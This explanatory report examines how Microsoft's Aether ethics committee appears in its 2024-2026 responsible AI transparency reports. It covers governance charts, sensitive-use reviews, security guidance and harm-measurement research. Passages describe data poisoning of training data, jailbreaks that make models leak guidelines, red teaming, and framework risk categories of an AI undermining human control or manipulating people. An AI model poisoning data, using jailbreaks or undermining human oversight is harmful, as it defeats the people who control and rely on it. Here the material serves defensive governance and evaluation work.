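# Microsoft's Aether Committee in the Responsible AI Transparency Reports of 2024 and 2025

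## What Aether is and where the two reports mention it

Aether is Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics. It has a main committee and several expert working groups. It advises the company's senior leaders, the office that writes Microsoft's rules on AI, and the engineering teams that work on responsible AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, founded it, and Horvitz has been its chair. *Aether Committee*, an undated page on Horvitz's own website, is the main source for how it works.

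Aether stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research" on Horvitz's page, but for "AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research" in the notes to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), and the company kept that wording in 2025. Horvitz's page gives the founding date as 2016, while the timeline in the 2024 report lists "Aether Committee established" under 2017. The two dates probably mark different starting points, because Horvitz's page also gives 2017 as the committee's first year. Horvitz and Smith may have agreed on the committee in 2016 and begun its work the following year, though neither source states this explicitly.

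Aether's purpose was to bring together people from across Microsoft who knew about AI technology, ethics, law and policy to recommend policies and practices for developing AI responsibly. The working groups do much of this work. Experts in its area co-chair each group, and members study new problems, agree on a point of view, build tools and write guidance for product teams. Aether also runs temporary projects. In what *Aether Committee* calls Laser studies, experts from several teams spend weeks or months studying one AI technology that might be disruptive, then report to senior leadership.

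In its early years, Aether helped write Microsoft's AI principles, and it set up and ran the company's review of sensitive uses, meaning uses of AI that could seriously harm someone or restrict their rights. In 2019 it helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, now leads. The new office took over the reviews and the responsibility for the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building and releasing AI systems, which the office's staff wrote with Aether's experts. According to *Aether Committee*, the committee then shifted to "its advisory role on frontier topics and rising challenges".

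The first transparency report appeared about five years after the Office of Responsible AI took over, so Aether is likely to have a fairly small place in the reports. This history comes from a page on the chair's own website, which is unlikely to understate the committee's influence, and the reports confirm only the outline of it.

### Why the reports exist

In July 2023 Microsoft promised to publish an annual report on its responsible AI program, its term for the people, rules and reviews through which it governs its AI. In the foreword to the 2024 report, Microsoft describes this as a step beyond the White House voluntary commitments, which it and other leading AI companies had agreed to. Those commitments cover matters such as outside testing of highly capable models before release. Because the annual report was Microsoft's own addition, the company has a good deal of freedom over its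 contents and could leave out an advisory committee without breaking any promise described in the foreword.

Smith and Crampton signed the first report, which came out in May 2024. Smith had co-founded Aether and Crampton had been its lawyer, so unfamiliarity with the committee is very unlikely to explain why the report mentions it only briefly. The report mostly covers 2023, with training figures through December 31 and counts of sensitive-use cases for that year, but it also covers some software tools that Microsoft released in February and March 2024.

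The second, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, followed in June 2025. Crampton signed again, this time with Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president. The report covers 2024 and a few developments from early 2025, including the Frontier Governance Framework, which Microsoft published that February. The framework is a policy for assessing severe risks from the most capable models.

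Both reports open with how Microsoft builds generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio and so on) and how it decides on releases, then turn to its support for customers and to its research and outside partnerships. Neither report has a separate section on Aether.

### Every mention of Aether

The main text of Microsoft's 2024 report, which is 36 pages long, mentions Aether four times, and three of those mentions have a note. The 2025 report mentions it once, with a footnote.

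| Report | Place | What appears there |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | p. 8, panel on cybersecurity | The "Aether Security Engineering Guidance", one of three security frameworks in a list |
| 2024 | p. 27, text on governance | Researchers in Aether, with those in Microsoft Research and the engineering teams, as the research branch of the program |
| 2024 | p. 27, timeline | The committee's establishment in 2017 |
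| 2024 | p. 34, text on research | Researchers affiliated with Microsoft Research and Aether, as authors of work published in 2023 |
| 2024 | Note 13, to p. 8 | A link to an email that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, sent to employees in March 2018 |
| 2024 | Notes 70 and 88, to pp. 27 and 34 | A one-sentence definition, identical in both |
| 2025 | Text on governance processes | Aether in a list of teams that belong to the responsible AI community |
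| 2025 | Footnote 10 | The full name, and a description of Aether as a source of subject-matter expertise |

The 2024 report first mentions Aether on page 8, without saying what it is. Note 13 explains little, since it leads to a six-year-old company email titled "Embracing our future: Intelligent Cloud and Intelligent Edge". The definition is on page 27, in note 70, where Microsoft says that Aether, through its main committee and working groups, draws on leading scientists and engineers for expert knowledge of current methods and new developments in putting the company's AI principles into effect.

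This definition covers only what kind of people take part and what they know about. It leaves out who the members are, whom they advise, how often they meet and whether anyone has to act on their recommendations. The 2024 report gives no headcount for Aether, though it does for other parts of the program. It lists over 400 people working on responsible AI, more than half of them full-time, and over 140 Responsible AI Champions, employees who help their own divisions follow the Standard.

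The reports never describe Aether as Horvitz's page does, as a committee that deliberates and sends recommendations to senior leaders. They call it a committee only in the timeline and the notes. In the running text, "Aether" is part of a document's title on page 8, and on pages 27 and 34 it is a place where researchers work or have an affiliation. Both of those passages name it in the same sentence as Microsoft Research, so a reader cannot tell which of the work is Aether's.

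The 2024 report describes some of Aether's work without naming Aether. On page 13, Microsoft presents its work on media provenance, the technology for certifying where an image or recording came from, as its own early effort. It says it founded Project Origin with the BBC, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and the New York Times, and later co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that sets a technical standard for such certification. According to *Aether Committee*, both grew out of a 2019 Aether project called Aether Media Provenance. On page 20, Microsoft dates the sensitive-uses program to 2017 but does not mention that Aether began it.

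So the number of mentions is a poor measure of how much Aether has done. It reflects how much Microsoft chose to attribute to Aether in a public account of its governance, which is very little. This may simply be because a company writing for customers and regulators has little reason to explain which internal group started what. Both reports usually use "we" as the subject of their sentences.

The 2025 report mentions Aether once, as part of a broad "Responsible AI community". This community consists of a narrower "Responsible AI Governance Community" "and other teams". The governance community is a chain of named roles. Corporate vice presidents answer for their own divisions, Division Leads run the day-to-day work under them, and Lead Responsible AI Champs keep teams informed and see that they follow the policies. Aether is one of the other teams, along with the responsible AI engineers,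 Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's AI systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft writes that all of these carry out critical functions in mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, but it doesn't specify which functions belong to Aether. The wording makes it fairly clear that Microsoft counts Aether among the teams that contribute to the program, but outside the line of people who are accountable for it.

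### The governance charts

Each report has a chart of how responsible AI is organized at Microsoft, and Aether has no box in either. The 2024 chart, on page 28, has four levels:

1. Microsoft Board
2. Responsible AI Council
3. Office of Responsible AI
4. Research, Policy and Engineering

The 2025 chart is the same except that the second level is now labelled "Executive Leadership". Microsoft still describes the council as the source of executive oversight in the text beside the chart, so only the label seems to have changed.

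The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees and guides the company's responsible AI policies and programs. Below the board, Nadella and the senior leadership team are in charge, and the Responsible AI Council is their forum for discussing responsible AI. Smith leads the council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. In 2024 Microsoft described its members as business leaders and representatives from research, policy and engineering, who met "regularly". In 2025 it said that the council met quarterly and included the vice presidents accountable for each division. One of the research representatives might have come from Aether, but the report does not identify them.

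The Office of Responsible AI does most of the governing. It defines who is responsible for what, leads the reviews of sensitive uses, and takes part in outside debates over new laws and standards. By 2025 it had a set procedure for making policy. The office's staff first decide which new rules or guidance the company needs, drawing on changes in regulation, the results of reviews and red teaming, and incident reports. They then consult researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy specialists while an engineering team builds the tools that go with the new rule. Microsoft does not name Aether in its description of the procedure, but Aether's experts could well be among the researchers consulted, since the committee's job is to advise.

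The chart does not show Aether's position, but the text of the 2024 report puts it in the research branch. That branch is on the bottom level of the chart, beneath the Office of Responsible AI, which Aether helped to create. This placement is reasonable if Aether is mainly a group of researchers. It fits less well with *Aether Committee*, which describes members from law and policy too, and guidance that goes directly to senior leadership as well as to the office. Both accounts may be accurate, because a chart with four levels cannot show advice that skips a level. But a reader who had only the chart would not learn that Microsoft has a standing ethics committee with access to its top executives.

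### Aether in 2026

Microsoft's latest *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), which is 69 pages long, no longer mentions Aether in its text or its 103 endnotes. Crampton is its only signatory. The upper levels of governance are much as before. The Responsible AI Council meets quarterly under Smith and Scott and includes vice presidents from every part of the business, and there is regular contact with the same committee of the board.

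Aether is absent from some passages where it might have appeared. Over the past year, Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, whose original version Aether's experts had helped draft. Microsoft says more than 80 people from over 30 teams in research, engineering, policy, security and product development worked on the new version, but it does not list the teams. The account of recent research credits a center within Microsoft Research and several groups of unnamed researchers.

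The report also introduces the Emerging Technologies program, which the Office of Responsible AI launched in 2025. The program examines new AI capabilities, such as memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, and gives product teams early guidance on risks that formal policy does not yet cover. This work is close to the role that *Aether Committee* gives to Aether after 2019, but the similarity does not show that the program has replaced Aether. Since its founding, the office has drawn on Aether's experts, and it could be doing so for this program. Microsoft does not discuss the relationship between the two.

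Aether's absence from the 2026 report also does not show that the committee has closed. The 2025 report gave it only one line and a footnote, and Microsoft could have dropped that line while reorganizing the whole report, without making any decision about Aether. Horvitz's page, which was online in September 2025, after the 2025 report came out, describes the committee in the present tense and names him as the only chair it has had. The page is undated, however, so the description may have been written earlier. The 2026 report neither confirms nor contradicts it.

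## What research advice the reports credit to Aether

Research is the only function that the 2024 report clearly gives Aether. On page 27, Microsoft credits its researchers, including those in Aether, with keeping the responsible AI program up to date on new issues. They study fairness, privacy, security, safety, transparency, how people work with AI and how it affects society, and they take part in wider debates about these subjects. On page 34, Microsoft describes work from 2023 on mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, three terms from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mapping means finding out what could go wrong, measuring means testing how often it does, and managing means reducing it.

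The reports present a security document that Microsoft calls by Aether's name and a page of research with seventeen citations. These are advice only in a loose sense, because Microsoft gives no example of Aether recommending something to a product team or an executive who then acted on it.

### The security guidance

The report uses the label "Aether Security Engineering Guidance" for *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a document from November 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) present it as the work of an Aether group on engineering practices for AI. They wrote it for people who review the security of products that contain or depend on machine learning.

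Threat modeling means working out early how someone could attack a system and which attacks matter most. Engineers usually draw the system and mark its trust boundaries, the lines between parts with different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* warns that data crossing such a line may need checking or blocking. Microsoft explains in its advice on AI systems that the method was developed for software with known code paths and predictable outputs. A machine learning model gets much of its behavior from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change how the product behaves without touching its code.

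Marshall and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data and the company that supplied it. Reviewers have to examine where the data is stored as well as the product. The guidance gives them questions, such as how the team would notice tampering and whether it could go back to an earlier version of the model. It then catalogs attacks, and most entries list defenses, a severity rating and the nearest equivalent in ordinary security, which helps security engineers and data scientists talk to each other.

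One entry describes a company that trains its models on oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker who breaks into the website can alter the figures, so the company trains on false data even though the attacker never enters its own systems. Marshall and colleagues rate this attack "important", one level below "critical". Their defenses include checking the data daily for unusual shifts and rejecting new data that makes the model perform worse. An attacker who changed the prices slowly might still get past the daily check. Marshall and colleagues call data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, partly because standard defenses did not exist.

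In the document, Aether's security engineering group also recommends that Microsoft invest in research on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a system reveals about any single record. The recommendation concerns membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Neither transparency report records whether Microsoft acted on the recommendation.

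The guidance probably did affect practice. All Microsoft products must go through the company's Security Development Lifecycle, which requires threat modeling, and the guidance supplements that step. Microsoft cites the guidance again on page 9 of the 2024 report as its reference for threat modeling, without naming Aether. Elsewhere, Microsoft recommends it for generative AI applications that handle sensitive data. But in the 2025 report, the company links only to its general page on threat modeling.

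Aether contributed to other security work. For the same working group, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a companion guide on ranking security flaws in AI systems. Microsoft also names Aether among the contributors to its framework for assessing AI security risks.

### Measuring harm with language models

One of the seventeen citations is to a method for measuring how often an AI product generates harmful content. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, argue that people may judge such content with more nuance, but that manual testing is too slow for the number of new models. Their method leaves the definitions to human experts and gives most of the remaining work to language models:

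1. Experts on a particular harm write templates for an imaginary user, with blanks for details such as a name and a topic. They also write grading guidelines, which define the harm, give examples and specify what counts as a defect.
2. Software fills in the blanks, and a language model plays the resulting user in a conversation with the system under test.
3. Another language model grades each conversation by the guidelines, giving a score and a written reason.
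4. Software collects the scores and calculates the defect rate.

If the experts grade violence from 1 to 10 and treat 7 or more as a defect, the calculation is:

defect rate = conversations scoring 7 or more ÷ all conversations

Suppose a company runs 400 simulated conversations with its travel chatbot, and 36 of them score 7 or more. The defect rate is 36 ÷ 400, or 9%. The company adds a filter, repeats the test and finds 12 defects, a rate of 3%. It now has good evidence that the filter helps on these tests, but it can't conclude that 3% of its real customers' conversations will contain violent content, because real customers may behave quite differently from the simulated ones.

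The rate also depends on how accurate the grader is. Magooda and colleagues checked this for groundedness, meaning whether an answer sticks to the documents supplied with the question. Human graders and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, scored the same 266 examples from 1 to 5. Their scores were identical in 60% of cases and no more than one point apart in 80.5%. Two graders picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. Magooda and colleagues had not yet measured how often two people agree, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from GPT-4's errors. The scoring guidelines may also have contributed, because they define 1 and 5 but give 2, 3 and 4 the same meaning, that the grader cannot tell.

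The authors then compared three unnamed models, using GPT-4 as both the simulated user and the grader. The table gives most of the defect rates.

| What the test looked for | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Protected text from songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
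| Protected text from books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Protected text from news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Leaking its guidelines after a jailbreak | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

Magooda and colleagues concluded that Models 2 and 3 might be more suitable for real products because they leaked less protected material and fewer guidelines. That seems right for songs, news and guidelines, where the gaps are large. But Model 1 did better on books, which they don't mention in their conclusion, and the paper gives no sample sizes for this comparison. The small differences in violent and hateful content could easily be noise.

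The paper acknowledges several limits. A defect rate of 0% means only that the system passed this set of tests. The simulated user may not talk like real people, and may miss how some groups speak, which would hide harms to those groups. GPT-4 sometimes gave different scores to the same conversation, so the researchers had it grade several times and took the most common result, at extra cost. It also sometimes justified a defect score by citing things that were not in the conversation. The researchers still advise treating the measured harm as a lower bound, which is a sensible precaution, though the method doesn't guarantee that the true rate is at least that high. Their biggest worry is the experts' material, because the system will still produce a rate if the definition of a harm is poor, and nothing in the output will show the problem.

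By the time of the 2024 report, a similar method was already in a product. Microsoft describes a tool for customers of its Azure cloud service that creates test conversations using prompt templates and a simulator. Microsoft says the tool draws on work from Microsoft Research, which it refined for the launch of its Copilot assistants, but it does not mention Aether in that passage.

The 2025 report describes a pipeline with the same basic design. A language model, the "adversarial conversation simulator", plays a hostile user and talks to the target system. An evaluator model then labels the conversations following instructions from human experts, and the final metric is the proportion of conversations with harmful content. Microsoft says it compares the evaluator's labels with human ones and improves them as needed, but this account gives no figures for how well the two agree.

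During 2024 Microsoft extended the pipeline to images, election information, and protected recipes and code. It tested audio by transcribing it and checking the text, which would miss anything harmful in the tone of a voice. The pipeline is very likely based on the 2023 framework, given how closely the two match, but Microsoft does not cite the paper when describing the pipeline.

### Anticipating harms, red teaming and overreliance

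Two of the other cited projects help people list the harms to measure. Microsoft's *Advancing transparency*, a summary of recent research that the 2024 report cites, describes both. AHA!, short for "anticipating harms of AI", is for unreleased products. A language model writes short fictional scenes in which the product goes wrong for different groups of people, and human readers judge the effects. In tests on several kinds of decision, this combination found a wider range of harms than people or language models did alone.

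AdaTest++ is a tool for red teaming, the kind of testing that the AI Red Team does. It builds on an earlier tool in which a language model suggests tests and adapts to the tester's feedback. The new version gives testers more control, with prompt templates and ways to test their own hypotheses. The researchers emphasize that nobody should fully automate this work.

The 2024 report also cites a literature review on overreliance, the tendency to accept AI output even when it is wrong. Microsoft uses the review to argue that developers should design products so that people rely on them appropriately. Research in *Advancing transparency* suggests that this is difficult, because adding an explanation to an AI's answer can make people rely on the answer more, whether or not it is right. Highlighting worked better in a study of programmers, who finished faster and made better-targeted changes when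 the tool marked the code they were most likely to need to edit.

### How much of the research is Aether's

The joint credit in the 2024 report could cover work in which Aether had almost no part. *Advancing transparency* gives stronger evidence of Aether's involvement. According to its editor's note, all the papers in it "include authors who contribute to Aether", and one of its own authors was Aether's director of user experience research and education. It covers AHA!, AdaTest++ and the measurement framework, but does not name the overreliance review.

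Even so, "include authors" could mean one person out of many. The measurement paper has seventeen authors, all affiliated with Microsoft. It has no acknowledgements section and never mentions Aether, so a reader cannot tell which of the seventeen belonged to the committee or whether Aether asked for the work. Microsoft had used similar wording in *Advancing human-centered AI* (2023) and *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022). In the 2022 article, Microsoft stated more explicitly that Aether had compiled the selection and that each paper had an Aether participant among its authors, but that the research extended beyond Aether.

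Only the security guidance states that an Aether group produced it. It is safest to describe the other work as research by Microsoft employees and outside collaborators, some of whom also contributed to Aether.

The research pages of the 2025 report no longer mention Aether. Microsoft credits several other groups by name:

- The Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a team within Microsoft Research, worked on how to measure AI risks. Its method starts with experts defining the risk in detail, then moves to test data, labeling and metrics. This takes up the problem that Magooda and colleagues left open, of how experts should write good definitions.
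- The AI Frontiers lab, which Microsoft set up in 2024, built an open framework for evaluating large models. Its researchers used it to compare twelve leading models, and found that none was best at everything.
- The AI & Society program brings in outside scholars. Some of its researchers worked with the Sociotechnical Alignment Center on the measurement method.

This change makes Aether's influence harder to trace, because nothing on these pages connects the work to the committee. But it is weak evidence that Aether had stopped doing research. People contribute to Aether while working elsewhere in the company, so members of the newly credited teams could also belong to it. The first report could not have credited the AI Frontiers lab, which did not exist in 2023, and this explains some of the change. Aether may have had a smaller role by 2025, or Microsoft may just have preferred to credit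 the teams that employ the researchers.

Microsoft cites the same review of overreliance on AI in both reports. The 2024 report cites it on a page that credits Microsoft Research and Aether, but the 2025 report credits "researchers across Microsoft", which is a reason to be careful about attributing the review to Aether.

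## Who reviews sensitive uses and frontier models

Both transparency reports put the Office of Responsible AI in charge of reviewing sensitive uses of AI, and neither describes a role for Aether in the reviews. They also don't mention Aether when describing how Microsoft checks generative AI products and models before release. Older accounts, by contrast, describe how the committee wrote the criteria for sensitive uses, advised on the hardest cases and turned down part of a police request for facial recognition.

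### How a Sensitive Uses review works

Microsoft employees must report an AI project to the Sensitive Uses program if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following. The examples come from Microsoft's 2025 report.

- **Affect someone's legal status or life opportunities**, as a system that prioritizes access to healthcare could.
- **Cause significant physical or psychological injury**, as a faulty safety alert system in a factory could.
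- **Restrict someone's human rights**, as computer vision in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

A team can't avoid review just because it designed the product for a harmless use, since foreseeable misuse also counts. *Aether Committee* gives a longer version of the criteria, in which legal status includes immigration and marital status, and life opportunities include credit, jobs, housing and insurance. The reports' test is broader as written, because it requires only that harm could happen, while the longer version requires a "significant probability" of harm.

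Microsoft's 2024 report describes the review of Copilot for Security, which helps analysts investigate cyberattacks. The product team first completed an impact assessment, which is required for every generative AI project and lists possible harms and ways to reduce them. With help from a Responsible AI Champion, the team recognized that the product might meet the criteria and submitted it early in development. The Sensitive Uses team confirmed that it did and worked with the developers on the main risks. Security analysts sometimes need to see offensive text or malicious code that a consumer product would block, so the developers made the tool show such material when an analyst asks for it.

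Particularly high-impact cases also go to the Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members come from research, policy and engineering and know about human rights, social science, privacy and security. Some of the researchers could belong to Aether, but neither report names the panel's members or says whether the program has to follow their advice.

A review ends with requirements specific to the project, which often go beyond the Responsible AI Standard. The 2025 report gives the example of Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiology report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, its developers turned the feature off by default and made radiologists approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with only minor edits. These figures are encouraging,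 but they measure acceptance, not accuracy, and radiologists who trusted the tool too much would also accept more drafts.

### The review of Copilot Voice

Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, came out in October 2024. It uses the audio abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft says that voice and audio bring new risks that call for additional review, but it does not specify which of the three criteria the product met.

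The Sensitive Uses team first arranged for groups inside and outside Microsoft to red team both GPT-4o and the finished product, with and without its extra safeguards. Testing both ways would help show how much protection the safeguards added.

The developers then measured the problems with a partly automated test, much like Microsoft's usual pipeline. People supplied some of the conversations, and human labelers checked the language model's grades by reading the text or listening to the audio, which can reveal a copied voice.

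Voice copying was one of the main risks of Copilot Voice, along with spoken jailbreaks and the reproduction of other people's material. Users choose from a fixed set of voices, so the developers built a check that compares the system's output with that set and blocks audio that differs too much from it. This design is sensible because the check works without identifying whose voice the system is imitating. The developers also trained the model further, changed its instructions and added filters on its inputs and outputs. The Sensitive Uses team helped write the public documentation on the product's limits.

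Microsoft gives no test results for Copilot Voice, so readers cannot tell how often the system copied voices before or after the changes. It also does not say whether the case went to the Panel or who gave the final approval. The case is a useful description of the work involved, but it gives little evidence of how strict the reviewers were.

### How many cases the program handles

The three transparency reports count cases over different periods and leave some totals out.

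| Period | Submissions | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the 2024 report | Over 900 | Not given |
| 2023 | 300 | Nearly 70% generative |
| 2024 | Not given | 77% generative |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | Over 30% related to AI agents or similar systems |
| 2019 to June 2026 | Over 1,900 | Not given |

If the first figure runs to the end of 2023, about 550 submissions arrived in the following eighteen months (1,900 − 900 − 450). That is about 31 a month, or roughly 370 for 2024, compared with 25 a month in 2023 and at least 37 a month in the latest period. The workload has therefore grown steadily, though the estimate is imprecise because the totals are rounded.

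Health and life sciences produced more cases than any other field in 2024, and cases involving scientific research increased. In the latest period, according to Microsoft's 2026 report, nearly 30% of cases involved systems built for particular customers.

None of the reports gives the number of projects that reviewers stopped or restricted, or the number of cases that reached the Panel. *Aether Committee* says that reviews have led Microsoft to decline some customers' projects and limit others, but gives no numbers either. The published figures therefore don't show whether a program that handles 450 cases a year is strict or lenient.

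### Aether's earlier part in the reviews

Aether's Sensitive Uses working group proposed the criteria in 2017. According to *Aether Committee*, reviewers examined each case in depth, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team and the company. The process included "potential gating", meaning it could hold back a product. While Aether ran the program, the working group took difficult cases to the main committee. When a case raised new questions, the committee took them to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and their trade-offs.

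An undated training page, Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describes a later version of the process, in which the Office of Responsible AI also takes part. A Responsible AI Champion gathers the facts with the office and looks for a similar past case. If there is none, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champion presents it to Aether's working group. The case can then go to the Aether Committee, which advises the Senior Leadership Team. The Senior Leadership Team decides on novel, high-impact cases.

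The page illustrates this with a law enforcement agency that wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Aether's working group decided on each use separately. It refused to support the use at traffic stops because the technology was not yet good enough to prevent serious harm from mistakes. A wrong match there could lead to a wrongful arrest, and Microsoft cites research showing that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often. After Microsoft explained the problem, the agency dropped its plan for traffic stops.

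Microsoft agreed to build a trial system for the two uses inside prisons, provided that people kept appropriate control over it and the agency trained its staff and exchanged feedback with Microsoft. Any wider use would need a new discussion.

This is the best evidence of Aether's influence on a decision. The page describes the working group's job as giving "insight and recommendations", but in this case the group decided what Microsoft would support. The case also suggests that the handover to the Office of Responsible AI was gradual, because the office was already gathering facts for cases that Aether's group decided. Natasha Crampton described a similar division of labor in ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, calling her office "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether.

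Other Microsoft documents support this. Microsoft (2020) lists input on sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, among Aether's work to date. Another training page names Aether as one of three bodies that govern responsible AI centrally, alongside the Senior Leadership Team and the Office of Responsible AI. This position is much more prominent than Aether's place in the 2025 report's list of "other teams".

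Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, studied Aether in 2020 as an example of how organizations apply AI principles. VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* reports her finding that the committee helped write Microsoft's internal policy on contracts with the US Defense Department. Such a policy could affect many projects, so Aether's influence probably extended beyond individual reviews. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her study also credits Aether with involving company leaders in these questions.

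The Sensitive Uses Panel now brings in specialists for the hardest cases, much as Aether's working group once did. The Panel may be the old group under a new name, or a new body with some of the same members. Microsoft does not explain in either transparency report how the Panel is related to Aether, or give readers any reason to link them.

### Checks on products and models before release

Generative AI products also go through review before deployment, whether or not they count as sensitive uses. According to the 2024 report, product teams first assess the risks and their own safeguards. Senior experts then review this work and can add recommendations or requirements before launch. If the experts find gaps, they agree on further steps with the team and its leaders. Microsoft calls this oversight by senior leadership, but it doesn't identify the experts.

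Teams that build on an existing model must review what is known about its abilities and limits. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft relied partly on OpenAI. The 2024 report presents Microsoft's own Standard, OpenAI's alignment research and OpenAI's preparedness framework, a policy on severe risks, as part of the foundation for safe deployment. The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models before release, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

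According to the 2025 report, teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, many of them for products that were switching to a newer model or adding images, audio or languages. To cope with the volume, Microsoft built a single internal tool for the paperwork and had Responsible AI Champions and other employees help teams prepare.

The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations that year on Copilot products and models. It covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. This covers the most important models well, although Microsoft does not define "flagship". Most of the 1,300 cases probably had no operation of their own. Product teams also do their own red teaming with the central team's tools, which is cheaper but less independent.

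The Phi models show how testing can change a model before release. Their developers repeatedly prepared safety data, trained the model on it, measured the results, had the AI Red Team attack promising versions, and used the failures to prepare more data. After several rounds, the Phi 3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average. One version of Phi 4 accepts speech, and in 27% of test prompts it guessed sensitive facts about the speaker, such as personality or country of origin. An instruction not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. But Phi is openly available, so a developer who runs it without that instruction would lose the protection.

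The Phi developers worked with responsible AI experts to decide when the models were safe enough to release. Microsoft does not identify the experts or mention Aether in its account of this work.

The reviews have since expanded. Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews from July 2025 to June 2026 and more than 100 AI Red Team operations in 2025. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. This should save experts' time, but a poorly written question could lead the software to select too few requirements for a risky product. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to check that the reviews suit the products.

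### The Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework grew out of voluntary safety commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI organizations made in May 2024. The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), tracks three abilities:

- helping someone develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping someone carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
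- completing expert-level tasks without human help, including AI research.

Microsoft assesses models in two stages, starting with difficult general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which serve as early warnings. The 2025 version required these tests for any model that Microsoft expected to reach the frontier or whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A model that does well enough then goes through a deeper assessment of the dangerous abilities themselves. The testers try to bring out its best performance, for example by training it further or connecting it to tools, because a determined attacker could do the same.

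Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each ability. For working without human help, the levels are roughly these:

| Rating | What the model can do alone |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Software tasks that take a person a few hours, with human help when something complex goes wrong |
| High | A range of general tasks that take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
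| Critical | All of the work of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labor |

A model rated low or medium can go ahead with ordinary safeguards. One rated high or critical needs further review and enough protection to bring its rating down to medium or below. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot achieve this. The ratings may also take into account how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including openly available models. This avoids holding back a model that adds little danger, but the standard could loosen as other companies release more dangerous models.

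The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a written case that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it and that the safeguards are adequate. The framework does not name these officers or limit who their delegates can be. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Crampton, reviews changes to the framework.

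Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the same approval rule and adds two abilities to the list. They are loss of control, where a model could undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut it down, and harmful manipulation, where it strategically distorts people's beliefs or behavior at scale. Microsoft has not yet set rating levels for either because it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. The executives therefore have no definition of a "high" risk of losing control, which makes this part of the policy much weaker than the rest.

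The update also changed the timing of tests. Under the first version, Microsoft had to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now does so only when something significantly changes a deployed model's risks, though it still runs the early-warning tests every six months. In the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says the update does not reflect "shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with dropping a fixed deadline, unless its practice had already changed.

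Neither version of the framework mentions Aether. Both acknowledge advice from internal and external experts on which abilities to track, and Aether's members could be among the internal ones. The framework applies mainly to models that Microsoft develops. The 2026 version covers another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft adds to its products without that much fine-tuning would fall outside this part of the framework, but would still go through pre-deployment review.

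### Aether and GPT-4

Aether examined at least one frontier model before its release. Horvitz's page, *Aether Committee*, describes Aether's Laser studies of early versions of GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The experts studied what each system could do and how it might cause harm, and recommended safeguards, further research and continuing reviews. Product teams received this guidance months before the systems became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Aether probably studied it in 2022, though the page gives no date.

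Neither transparency report mentions these studies. The 2024 report has a long case study of GitHub Copilot, in which Microsoft credits the product team and its Responsible AI Champions with assessing the risks. That report may omit the studies because it concentrates on 2023 and both were probably finished by then. Horvitz chaired the committee, so there is little reason to doubt that Aether studied GPT-4 early. However, his page does not record which recommendations the product teams adopted or whether the study changed the release.

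## What outside observers made of the reports

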